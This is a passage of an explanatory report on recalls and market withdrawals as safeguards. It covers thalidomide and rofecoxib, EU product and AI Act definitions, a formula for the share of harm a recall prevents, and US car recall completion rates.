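# Recalls and market withdrawals as safeguards, and what happens when a product cannot be taken back

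## What a recall is and what it needs in order to work

A recall is an organised effort to take back, repair or disable a product that people already own or use, usually because evidence of danger has emerged since it went on sale. Manufacturers recall cars, toys, food, medical implants and, more recently, software, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because a public authority orders it. Regulators let a product onto the market after limited testing, watch what happens, and rely on recalls to reverse the decision if it turns out badly. How well a recall can do this varies greatly from product to product.

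### Why testing before sale misses harms

Medicines are tested more before sale than almost anything else people buy, so they show the limits of testing well. Trials enrol far fewer people than will eventually take the medicine, so they may miss rare harms, and they often end before slow harms appear. They can also miss harms that nobody thought to look for, such as the birth defects that thalidomide, a 1950s sedative, caused when women took it during pregnancy.

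Suppose a drug injures a fraction r of the people who take it, and n patients take it in a trial. The chance that none of them is injured is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if no patient is injured, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for groups of more than 30. If none of 3,000 patients is injured, the true rate may still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 injuries if a million people then took the drug.

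Most new drugs have a smaller record than that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 medicines with new active substances that the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken at least one dose before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, a harm that nobody experienced in groups of those sizes could still affect up to about 1 in 600 and 1 in 111 people, respectively. The yearly median was about 1,900 in 2011 but has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017, partly because more of the new drugs are for rare diseases or narrowly selected patients.

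Trials provide even less evidence about long-term use. For drugs that people will take for six months or more against conditions that are not life-threatening, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of patients and still not appear in such a trial. The trials of Picato, a gel for sun-damaged skin, were too short. According to Bouwman and colleagues, 1,165 patients used it before its approval in 2012, none for longer than three days. It was later associated with a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020.

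The rule of three, if anything, overstates what trials can detect, since it assumes that an injury will stand out when it happens. Heart attacks caused by a drug look like any others, so researchers can find the excess only by comparing large groups.

More testing would require very large trials and delay treatment for people who would benefit. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients without a single injury. Because of the delay, the FDA accepts smaller trials for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that some risks will come to light only once tens of thousands or millions of patients use the product. The US National Academies describe the discovery of new side effects after approval as "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs". Most other goods go on sale with far less testing. For ordinary consumer products,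 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, requires the manufacturer to prepare an internal risk analysis and a technical file.

### Recall, withdrawal and ban

Recalls, withdrawals and bans are different actions, though newspapers use the words loosely. A recall applies to units that users already have, and aims to get them returned, repaired, disabled or otherwise taken out of use. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product that is on the market. A ban legally prohibits making, selling or using a kind of product, whoever makes it.

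The General Product Safety Regulation draws the line between the first two in the same place. A recall is "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have in their hands, while a withdrawal is aimed at "preventing a product in the supply chain" from reaching the market. A carmaker that withdraws a model has done nothing about the cars on the road. With a prescription drug the difference matters less, since patients soon finish what they have and cannot get more, so withdrawal ends most use within weeks or months. (The regulation itself leaves out medicines, food and living plants, which have their own laws.)

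The European Commission may ban the sale of a product, or a whole category of products, that presents a serious risk requiring action across the Union, although the regulation does not define "ban". The ban extends to exports unless the Commission expressly allows them, and it must have an end date. Such a ban also affects only supply, so people who have already bought the product still have it unless a recall follows.

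The EU's 2024 AI Act adapts the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" to software. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, withdrawal keeps its ordinary meaning, but the recall of an AI system covers its "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". Disabling a system therefore counts as a recall, even if nothing is physically returned. The definition applies to systems that have gone to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. Lawmakers amended *Article 3* in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged. The Act separately lets the Commission order the recall of a general-purpose AI model, a power that matters most for models anyone can download.

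Whether anyone can disable an AI model depends on who has its weights. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can end everyone's access. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download, run, alter and pass on its weights. The provider cannot disable those copies and usually does not know where they are.

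### The steps of a recall

For a recall to prevent anything, a series of events has to take place in order:

1. The product harms someone.
2. Someone reports the harm.
3. Someone links it to the product.
4. Someone with the power to act decides to do so.
5. The people who hold the product hear about it.
6. They stop using it, send it back or get it repaired.
7. It stays out of use.

The best evidence on the early steps again comes from drugs. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015). Severe reactions are not reliably reported either. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often a reaction to a drug, large areas of skin die and peel away, so it is hard to overlook. Yet only 4% of Canada's 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse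 drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022). Low reporting doesn't always prevent a recall, because a handful of reports can be enough when the injury is distinctive. It is a bigger problem when the injury is common and the only clue is that there are too many cases.

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a consumer product must notify the authorities of deaths and serious health effects without undue delay after learning of them. This helps only if the manufacturer hears of the harm and someone can tell which product was involved. To make products identifiable, the EU also requires them to carry a batch number, serial number or similar mark.

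Linking a harm to a product and deciding to withdraw it takes years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators took off the market between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years, or 3 years for drugs launched after 1960. Doctors have become quicker to publish a first report, but withdrawal decisions have not sped up correspondingly. The best available evidence was case reports in 71% of cases and randomised trials in about 6%. Case reports are doctors' descriptions of what happened to particular patients. Officials probably need time to decide on such weak evidence, which would explain part of the delay. Some of that caution is reasonable, because a hasty withdrawal can take away a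 drug that does more good than harm.

A decision also applies only where the decision-maker has authority. Of the 462 drugs, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. Some drugs were withdrawn in few countries because they were never sold in the others, but Onakpoya and colleagues also found markedly fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on any other continent, and often longer delays.

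Of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues studied, 42 had lost their authorisation by October 2025. Companies gave commercial reasons for 41 of these and cited safety only for Picato. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that risk management after approval has been adequate. That may be right, but it is early to say so, because many of the medicines approved between 2011 and 2023 have been on sale for less than 10 years. That was the median time from launch to first withdrawal among the drugs launched after 1960 that Onakpoya and colleagues studied.

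Once someone has decided on a recall, the people who own the product have to act, but many do not know that they own a recalled item. The preamble to the European Union's regulation calls direct contact the most effective way to reach them, and the regulation requires companies to use whatever customer data they already hold to do so. Companies must rely on public notices to reach everyone else. According to the preamble, a third of consumers keep using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice, though it gives no source for that figure. Notices must now tell people to stop using the product immediately, and must avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" that make the danger sound smaller. The company must also offer a free remedy, normally with a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

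The last step, keeping the product off the market, gets the least attention. A recalled product can return through resale or copies, or be replaced by a substitute that is just as harmful. EU authorities can order an online marketplace to remove offers of a dangerous product, and the marketplace then has two working days to act. Dinitrophenol, once a popular weight-loss drug, left the US market in 1938, but the FDA had to prohibit its use in humans again in 1986.

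### A measure of what a recall achieves

It helps to have one yardstick for cases as different as a drug, a car and an AI model. The one used from here on is the share of a product's total lifetime harm that the recall avoids:

**share of lifetime harm avoided = p × c × s − k**

- p, the preventable share, is the part of the product's total lifetime harm that can still be prevented when the recall begins.
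- c, the reach, is the share of units in use that the recall finds and puts out of use or repairs.
- s, the permanence, is the share of the prevented harm that stays prevented, because nobody copies or resells the units or replaces them with something equally harmful.
- k, the cost of removal, is the harm that taking the product away itself causes, as a share of the product's lifetime harm.

The first four steps of a recall determine p, which falls with every year that injuries go unreported or officials hesitate. Harm counts as preventable only if ending use now would avert it, so a cancer that past exposure has already started is not part of p, even if it won't be diagnosed for another decade. The fifth and sixth steps determine c, and the seventh is s. If a third of owners ignore the notice, a recall that relies on owners to act cannot get c much above two thirds, even if every owner sees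 it.

The remaining quantity, k, is the harm the recall itself causes, as a share of the product's harm. For example, patients may lose a treatment that worked for them, or surgeons may have to operate to remove an implant. This share can be large for a product that does much good and little damage, and it can exceed 1. Whenever k is greater than p × c × s, the recall does more harm than it prevents.

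A hypothetical product would cause 1,000 equally serious injuries over its lifetime if nobody intervened. Its values are p = 0.6, c = 0.7, s = 0.9 and k = 0.02. When the recall begins, 400 of the injuries have happened or can no longer be avoided, leaving 600 that could be prevented. The recall reaches 70% of the units, which prevents 420. A tenth of that gain is lost because units are resold or replaced by something as harmful, leaving 378. Removing the product causes harm equal to 20 injuries, so the net benefit is equal to preventing 358 injuries, or 0.378 − 0.02 = 0.358 in the formula.

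Nearly two thirds of the harm still occurs, even though none of those inputs looks bad. Finding every unit (c = 1) would raise the result only to 0.52, and nothing that happens after the recall begins can raise it above p. One very low factor is enough to ruin the result. With s at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same recall prevents about 2% of the harm.

The formula is an accounting aid with rough inputs. For most products nobody has measured lifetime harm, so p and k have to be estimated. Multiplying by c assumes that the units a recall misses are no more dangerous than the ones it finds, which is doubtful if, for example, the oldest units are both the most dangerous and the hardest to trace. The factors also affect one another, since a slow recall lowers p and gives owners time to scatter, which lowers c. The formula also leaves out any extra care that manufacturers take beforehand because they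 fear a recall. Even a well-run recall cannot undo the injuries of those among the 400 who were hurt before it began.

This report treats a recall as a good backstop only if most of the harm still lies ahead when the recall begins, the recall reaches most units, those units stay out of use, and removing them does little damage of its own. It uses these conditions to examine the presumption that regulators and companies can leave some harms to be discovered after release because they can always take the product back.

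## Withdrawing a drug: thalidomide and rofecoxib

Prescription drugs are among the easiest products to take back, because patients soon run out. The reach, c, is therefore close to 1, and the result depends mostly on how much of the harm is still to come when someone decides to act. The two best-known withdrawals, of thalidomide in West Germany in 1961 and of the painkiller rofecoxib worldwide in 2004, began late but then went quickly.

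### Thalidomide, from launch to withdrawal

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan, as a sedative that was supposedly harmless even in overdose. *The History of Thalidomide* traces that belief to poor animal tests. The company's researchers gave mice very large doses and none died, but they did not measure how much of the drug reached the blood. Thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, so the mice had absorbed very little. When the chief pharmacologist of Distillers, the British licensee, later gave mice a finely ground form in sugar solution, it was highly toxic. Nobody had given the drug to pregnant animals before it went on sale.

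Nerve damage was the first harm that doctors linked to thalidomide. In October 1959 a neurologist, R. Voss, told Grünenthal that three patients had developed it after a year on Contergan. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although doctors and pharmacists had been telling its representatives about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Voss presented his cases at a congress in April 1960, and other doctors then reported their own. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases to long-term use, and Grünenthal took steps to restrict the drug to prescription.

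Meanwhile, women who had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy were giving birth to children with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. The condition was so rare that a Munich gynaecologist who described a case in 1959 could find no other in the German literature. Paediatricians noticed that cases were increasing, and by August 1961 one of them, Widukind Lenz, estimated that severe limb defects had become ten times as common in Hamburg.

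Finding the cause was much harder. Thalidomide harms the embryo between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so doctors had to ask mothers about drugs they had taken about eight months before the birth. Some had taken thalidomide unknowingly, in mixtures whose labels did not name it. Others had taken it outside that period and had healthy children, which made the drug seem safe.

False information caused further delay. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had detailed histories of 20 affected children, five of which mentioned Contergan. Someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births, so he set aside the idea that the drug was responsible. When Lenz came to him with the same suspicion in November, Weicker rechecked his files, which had grown since August, and found 34 mothers who had taken the drug. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November.

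William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had suspected thalidomide months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similar limb defects at a hospital where he had never seen one before, and thalidomide was the only drug in their mothers' notes. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. Distillers' Australian representatives promised to pass his concerns on to London, where the company received them on 21 November. The hospital had acted within days of the third birth, but it took another five months for the warning to reach people who could act nationally.

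Thalidomide left the German and British markets that November, four years after its launch. By then, companies had sold it in 46 countries. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that over 10,000 children were born with severe malformations and notes that up to 40% of the badly affected babies died in infancy. The true total is unknown, partly because many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

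In April 1962 some experts still doubted that thalidomide was responsible, including Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on the causes of birth defects. For him the real proof came when the epidemic disappeared after the drug was withdrawn. A regulator that required this proof first could never have acted, because only withdrawing the drug could produce it.

### What slower countries lost

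The German decision had no legal force in Japan, where the company Dai-Nippon made thalidomide by its own process under its own patent. The company kept selling the drug until September 1962, ten months after the withdrawal in Europe. Ryoji Kayamori, in the *Proceedings of the International Symposium on Thalidomide Embryopathy in Tokyo, 2015* (2017), counts 309 Japanese victims, 162 of them born in 1962. He estimates that without the delay 50 or more children born in 1963 or later, about a sixth of the total, might have been spared.

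That estimate is probably too low. A woman who took the drug in the dangerous weeks gave birth about eight months later, so a Japanese withdrawal at the end of November 1961 would have protected most children born from about August 1962. Kayamori counts none of the victims born between then and December, in the worst year. His figures also include children born in 1964 or later, long after the last sales should have stopped having an effect, presumably because some women had kept tablets at home. Japanese pharmacies had sold thalidomide both with and without a prescription, according to *Past Issues*, a Japanese account of past drug disasters.

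Canada was slow too. After the withdrawal, several doctors wrote to the government in protest, according to Medical Xpress (2018). C. A. Morrell, the head of the country's drug regulator, told one of them that thalidomide might well return to the market if the profession took a stand.

The United States escaped most of the harm because the FDA had not approved the drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer evaluating it, worried about the reports of nerve damage and about possible effects in pregnancy, and withheld approval until news of the harm arrived from Europe. Even so, the manufacturer's American partners had sent millions of pills to doctors for what Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes as "so-called clinical trials". The American public began to hear of the danger only in the summer of 1962.

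### Rofecoxib and the argument over VIGOR

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999. Much of what followed happened because heart attacks in elderly people with arthritis are not conspicuous, unlike the missing arms of children exposed to thalidomide before birth.

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation, while blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2. To test whether it was easier on the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took rofecoxib and half naproxen. The review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the two drugs worked about equally well against the arthritis and that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the gut. However, people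 on rofecoxib had more heart attacks, about five times as many as those on naproxen according to the FDA's files.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so this result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, so it might well protect the heart. But researchers had known since the mid-1990s that rofecoxib reduces the body's production of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clotting. The investigators presented the finding in 2000 purely as a benefit of naproxen.

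Their reading is hard to accept because naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to make a harmless drug look five times as dangerous. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks than people who were not. Protection of that size would make a harmless drug look only 1.16 times as dangerous as naproxen (1 ÷ 0.86). Studies funded by Merck tended to find a larger benefit than the others.

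Most of those studies appeared in 2002 or later, so nobody could have done the calculation in 2000. But people could already see then that a drug on sale might multiply the risk of heart attacks. A placebo-controlled trial could have tested this directly, though nobody ran one for that purpose.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps from returning. This time the comparison was with placebo. Among the 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The rates were 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. On 30 September 2004, Merck announced that it was withdrawing rofecoxib worldwide, after about 80 million people had taken it.

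### When the evidence was sufficient

Jüni and colleagues investigated whether anyone could have seen the danger sooner. They collected 18 randomised trials of rofecoxib, covering 25,273 patients with arthritis or back pain, and ordered them by when the data first became available to the FDA, at a conference or in a journal. They then did a cumulative meta-analysis, recalculating the combined result each time they added a trial, to show what an attentive observer could have known at each date.

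By the end of 2000, 52 heart attacks had occurred in the trials, and patients taking rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data barely changed the estimate. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

Their case is weakened by the fact that most of the signal came from comparisons with naproxen, where the relative risk was 2.93. Against placebo it was 1.04, almost no increase, although the interval of 0.34 to 3.12 was too wide to rule out much. Jüni and colleagues point out that the difference between the comparison groups could easily be chance, but someone who believed the naproxen explanation in 2000 could still have believed it after seeing these numbers. Repeated recalculation also makes it more likely that a harmless drug will cross the usual threshold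 of significance at some point.

A later analysis avoids the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues pooled 30 of Merck's rofecoxib trials, including unpublished ones, with 20,152 participants in total. HCPLive and HealthDay reported that 21 of these trials were complete by December 2000, when deaths and clotting events were 2.18 times as frequent on rofecoxib as on placebo. The excess was 35% in the data up to June 2001, 39% up to April 2002 and 43% up to September 2004. The first estimate was evidently too high, as early estimates from few events often are, but every estimate showed more events on rofecoxib. Merck had the unpublished data and outsiders did not, so the company could have done this analysis years before anyone else.

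Medical records could also have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched the records of British general practitioners and found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared these patients with similar users who had not, and separately compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before the event with that patient's earlier use. The first method would have shown an increased risk three years after the launch, and the second after two years, in May 2001, when the estimated risk was almost four times as high (interval 1.88 to 8.25).

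This is encouraging for surveillance, but the researchers already knew which drug and which injury to look for. Comparing patients with their own past can also exaggerate the risk of a drug that is quickly gaining popularity, because people are more likely to be taking it in later periods whether or not it harms them. The two methods also gave quite different results over the whole five years, an 18% increase and an 83% increase. It seems that the evidence justified at least a suspension by mid-2001, and that the argument for withdrawal grew stronger each year after that.

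### How much of the harm was preventable

In early 2005, David Graham of the FDA's drug safety office, Campen and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the harm done by rofecoxib. They studied all patients aged 18 to 84 whom the health insurer Kaiser Permanente had treated with an anti-inflammatory painkiller in California between 1999 and 2001. They compared the painkillers taken by patients who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with those taken by patients who did not. They estimated that the United States had as many as 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease while the drug was on sale. HealthDay (2005) reported that up to 40% of those cases may have been fatal, which would be up to 56,000 deaths.

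National estimates of this kind depend on which patients are considered. Jüni and colleagues calculated that among people like those in the trials, rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 patients who took it for a year. Among ordinary users in Tennessee, over 40% of whom already had a history of cardiovascular disease, the figure was one for every 70, about eight times the harm at the same relative risk. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide, but they applied the excess from APPROVe, where treatment was planned to last three years, to all 80 million people who ever took rofecoxib. Many of them must have taken it for only a few weeks, so the estimate is almost certainly too high.

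Merck disputed the size of the problem at each stage. Its researchers published two meta-analyses, one that found no increase in cardiovascular risk and one that found an increase only in comparison with naproxen. When it withdrew the drug, the company said that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. If so, most short-term users were never in danger, and the estimates above would be considerably lower. The other evidence gives this claim limited support. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled, the relative risk was about the same whether a trial lasted more or less than six months. In the British records, the risk was raised after three months of continuous use but not clearly before.

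The share of the harm that an earlier withdrawal would have avoided depends less on the absolute number of cases than on their timing. Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months, of which 19 had passed by the end of 2000. If use was even, 70% of the harm came afterwards. New drugs usually start slowly, so the true share may well be higher. But pooling the data and reaching a decision would have taken time, and allowing six months for that lowers the share to about 60%. On Graham's upper figure, between 84,000 and 98,000 American cases happened after Merck or the FDA could have acted.

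The preventable share p is slightly different because it includes the harm the drug would have gone on to do without a withdrawal. That harm depends on how long the drug would have stayed on sale. Assuming steady use, the values are as follows.

| Time on sale without a withdrawal | p at the end of 2000 | p in September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 15 years | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 20 years | 0.92 | 0.73 |

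So even the late withdrawal probably prevented at least half of the harm, if the danger ends when people stop taking the drug. The British data suggest it does, because people whose last prescription was three to six months old had no higher risk than people who had stopped earlier.

Permanence is less certain, because people in pain need another painkiller. Rofecoxib's main competitor, celecoxib, also blocks COX-2 and remained on sale. Across six placebo-controlled trials with 7,950 patients, celecoxib raised cardiovascular risk by 60% overall, according to *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*. The highest dose roughly tripled the risk, while 400 mg once a day showed no clear increase. A patient who switched to a modest dose of celecoxib was probably better off, but one who switched to a high dose may have gained nothing. Someone who went back to naproxen lost the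 protection against ulcers that rofecoxib had offered, and that loss is part of k.

### The wider record of drug withdrawals

Thalidomide and rofecoxib are famous partly because they were so harmful, so they may not be typical. For their Oxford review, Onakpoya and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's lists of banned and restricted products, drug regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases, and found 644 withdrawn products. After they removed herbal and over-the-counter products, commercial withdrawals and a few others, 462 remained. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, in 18% of cases, and deaths contributed to 25% of withdrawals.

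Rofecoxib was unusual in that it was withdrawn because of a randomised trial, but regulators and companies have come to rely less on case reports like those of Lenz and McBride. Such reports were the basis for 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% among those launched in the 1990s and 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 drugs.

The review also found that newer drugs left the market sooner after launch than older ones, but this may partly reflect when the data end. The latest withdrawals date from 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within eight years, while a drug launched in 1960 could be included even if it stayed on the market for half a century.

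Few of the 462 withdrawals were worldwide, so the gap between Germany and Japan in 1962 was not unusual. An earlier review by the same team, of 95 drugs that doctors had linked to deaths, found similar inconsistencies between countries. The 50 countries of Europe withdrew 309 products between them, and the 54 countries of Africa withdrew 63. The World Health Organization considered that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety, and that 39% lacked adequate regulatory capacity. Weak regulators would explain both Africa's longer delays and its fewer withdrawals, but Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on which countries had approved which drugs.

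Fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn because of adverse reactions. This low rate may mean that most approved drugs are safe enough, but it may also mean that some harmful drugs are still on sale because nobody has linked them to the harm they cause.

### Why withdrawal works once someone decides

A prescription drug passes from the manufacturer to wholesalers and then to pharmacies, where a pharmacist dispenses it only if a doctor has prescribed it. Any of these licensed businesses and professionals can stop it from reaching the patient. Nobody has to trace the patients, because most return when their supply runs out and the pharmacist tells them the drug is no longer available. Even a patient who ignores every announcement eventually stops taking the drug. By contrast, someone who ignores a letter about a faulty car can keep driving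 it, and a patient with a faulty implant cannot simply stop using it.

German birth records show that the number of children born with thalidomide injuries fell rapidly after the withdrawal, once the women who had already taken the drug had given birth. The withdrawal came too late to help those last children, so they count against p and not against c.

Where thalidomide lingered, it had usually bypassed the prescription chain. Some people bought it without a prescription, and doctors in Britain and America handed out free samples. It was also an unlisted ingredient in other products, such as a German influenza remedy on sale since 1956. Pharmacists could not stop these people from taking the drug by refusing a refill, and a woman with half a packet in the cupboard might not know that the newspaper warnings applied to her. The same problem would affect any drug that people buy in quantity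 and keep for occasional use.

### Warnings and restricted supply

Regulators often try a warning before a withdrawal, because a warning keeps the drug available to people who can take it safely. But warnings work only if doctors and patients change their habits, and often they do not. Cisapride, a heartburn medicine, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the label and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about the danger, but over the following year doctors prescribed the drug to such patients almost as often as before. General sales in the United States ended in 2000.

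Thalidomide returned under much stricter controls. According to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, a doctor reported in 1965 that the drug relieved a painful complication of leprosy. It later proved effective against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and Japan approved it for that use in 2008. In the United States, patients must enrol in a programme called S.T.E.P.S. before they can receive the drug. *Potential Use of Thalidomide in Glioblastoma Treatment* reports that women who could become pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test before they start and another every four weeks, and must use two methods of contraception. Men must use condoms or abstain from sex.

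Under these rules, the gatekeepers refuse only people who do not meet the conditions, rather than everyone, so safety does not depend on each patient having read a leaflet. The approach has spread. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* examined the 62 special risk programmes the FDA then had for drugs, 11 of which aimed to prevent birth defects.

The system fails when the drug reaches someone other than the registered patient. In Brazil, where leprosy is still common, some patients have shared their thalidomide, and children have again been born with the injuries seen in the 1960s. Vargesson attributes this to patients who did not understand the danger or had not been told about it. A complete withdrawal would have prevented those injuries, but it would also have denied the drug to leprosy patients who benefit from it.

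### Withdrawals that take away a useful drug

The Canadian doctors who wanted thalidomide back were wrong about its use as a sedative, but their general complaint was reasonable. A withdrawal takes a drug away from everybody, including patients who do well on it and are in no danger. Onakpoya and colleagues list the loss of effective medicines among the harms of withdrawal, and note that withdrawals become contentious when the drug has not been proven to cause the injury. Most withdrawals have rested on case reports, so some were probably mistakes.

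Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness, is the usual example. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 while facing lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and in 2013 the FDA approved a medicine with the same two active ingredients. The withdrawal left American women without a useful drug for thirty years and prevented no birth defects, so in the formula p × c × s had nothing to multiply and only k remained.

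How much doubt a regulator should tolerate therefore depends on what patients stand to lose. Let q be the probability that a drug causes a serious injury, H the harm that withdrawal would prevent if it does, and B the benefit that patients would lose whether or not it does. Withdrawal is worthwhile when q × H is greater than B. With thalidomide, H was enormous and B was small for a pregnant woman, who could do without a sedative, so a suspicion much weaker than McBride's would have been enough to justify keeping it from her. Merck itself cited the availability of other treatments when it withdrew rofecoxib, and those treatments had also been available in 2000. Withdrawing the only treatment for a fatal disease would require a much higher q.

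Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators consider temporary suspensions or restrictions while they carry out proper studies, which they should start as soon as the first reports come in. If the suspicion proves wrong, patients then lose the drug for months instead of decades. A suspension has this advantage only if someone does the studies and the manufacturer is still willing to sell the drug afterwards. Bendectin's manufacturer was unwilling to sell it, even though regulators had never ordered it off the market.

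## Recalling cars: Takata airbags and remote software repairs

A car can stay on the road for twenty years, so a carmaker has to find each faulty one and get someone to bring it in. Car recalls are usually weakest on reach, c, which was close to 1 for prescription drugs.

### How an American recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, but manufacturers carry them out. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the procedure runs as follows:

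1. When the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaches a federal standard, the manufacturer files a report describing the fault and the planned remedy.
2. Within 60 days of filing, the manufacturer notifies owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again later.
3. A dealer repairs the vehicle free of charge.
4. The manufacturer tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for eight quarters and then once a year for three years.

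Recalls do not expire, so an owner can still ask for the repair after the reporting has ended. But federal law does not require owners to have it done. The law bars companies from selling a new car or renting out any car with an outstanding recall, but the ban does not cover used-car sales.

NHTSA (2026) counted 997 recalls in 2025, covering 31.3 million vehicles, tyres, child seats and other items. Of these, 891 were vehicle recalls, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Manufacturers started most of them without the agency's influence, but the 102 that NHTSA influenced covered half of the vehicles.

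NHTSA measures success by the completion rate:

**completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)**

Leaving out scrapped cars is reasonable, since they can no longer hurt anyone, but the rate can then rise without any more repairs. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100 cars and repairs 60, a rate of 60%. If 20 of the others are then scrapped, the rate becomes 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Exported cars are also left out, although they may be just as dangerous abroad. NHTSA cannot verify the manufacturers' figures for repairs or deductions.

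For recalls that began in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4%, the highest since at least 2014. The lowest in that period was 61.5%, for 2021. These seem to be averages across recalls, so a recall of 30 trailers counts as much as a recall of a million cars. Of all the light vehicles that the major carmakers recalled between 2010 and 2022, about 61% had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report. Completion rates are much lower for tyres, child seats and equipment, none of which averaged more than 28% for recalls from 2023. Cars have higher rates mainly because owners register them with the state, which gives manufacturers an address to write to.

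### Why cars stay unrepaired

A vehicle's age makes the biggest difference to whether it gets repaired. In recalls from 2018 to 2022 whose oldest vehicles were no more than three years old, manufacturers repaired 84% of the vehicles. The share was 63% when the oldest were four to nine years old, and 34% when they were ten or more. New cars go back to the dealer who sold them for servicing under warranty, so the dealer knows who owns them, while older cars go to independent garages and change hands. At the end of 2018, NHTSA reported that two carmakers affected by the Takata recalls had found that 73% of the new addresses they traced for cars belonged to new owners.

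Waiting for parts also lowers the repair rate. When manufacturers could offer the remedy within 60 days of the defect report, they eventually repaired about 67% of vehicles, against about 45% when it took a year or more. Some of that gap is probably due to the Takata recalls, which involved both long waits and old cars. Between 2021 and 2025 manufacturers had a remedy within two months for 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, because the largest recalls need the most parts.

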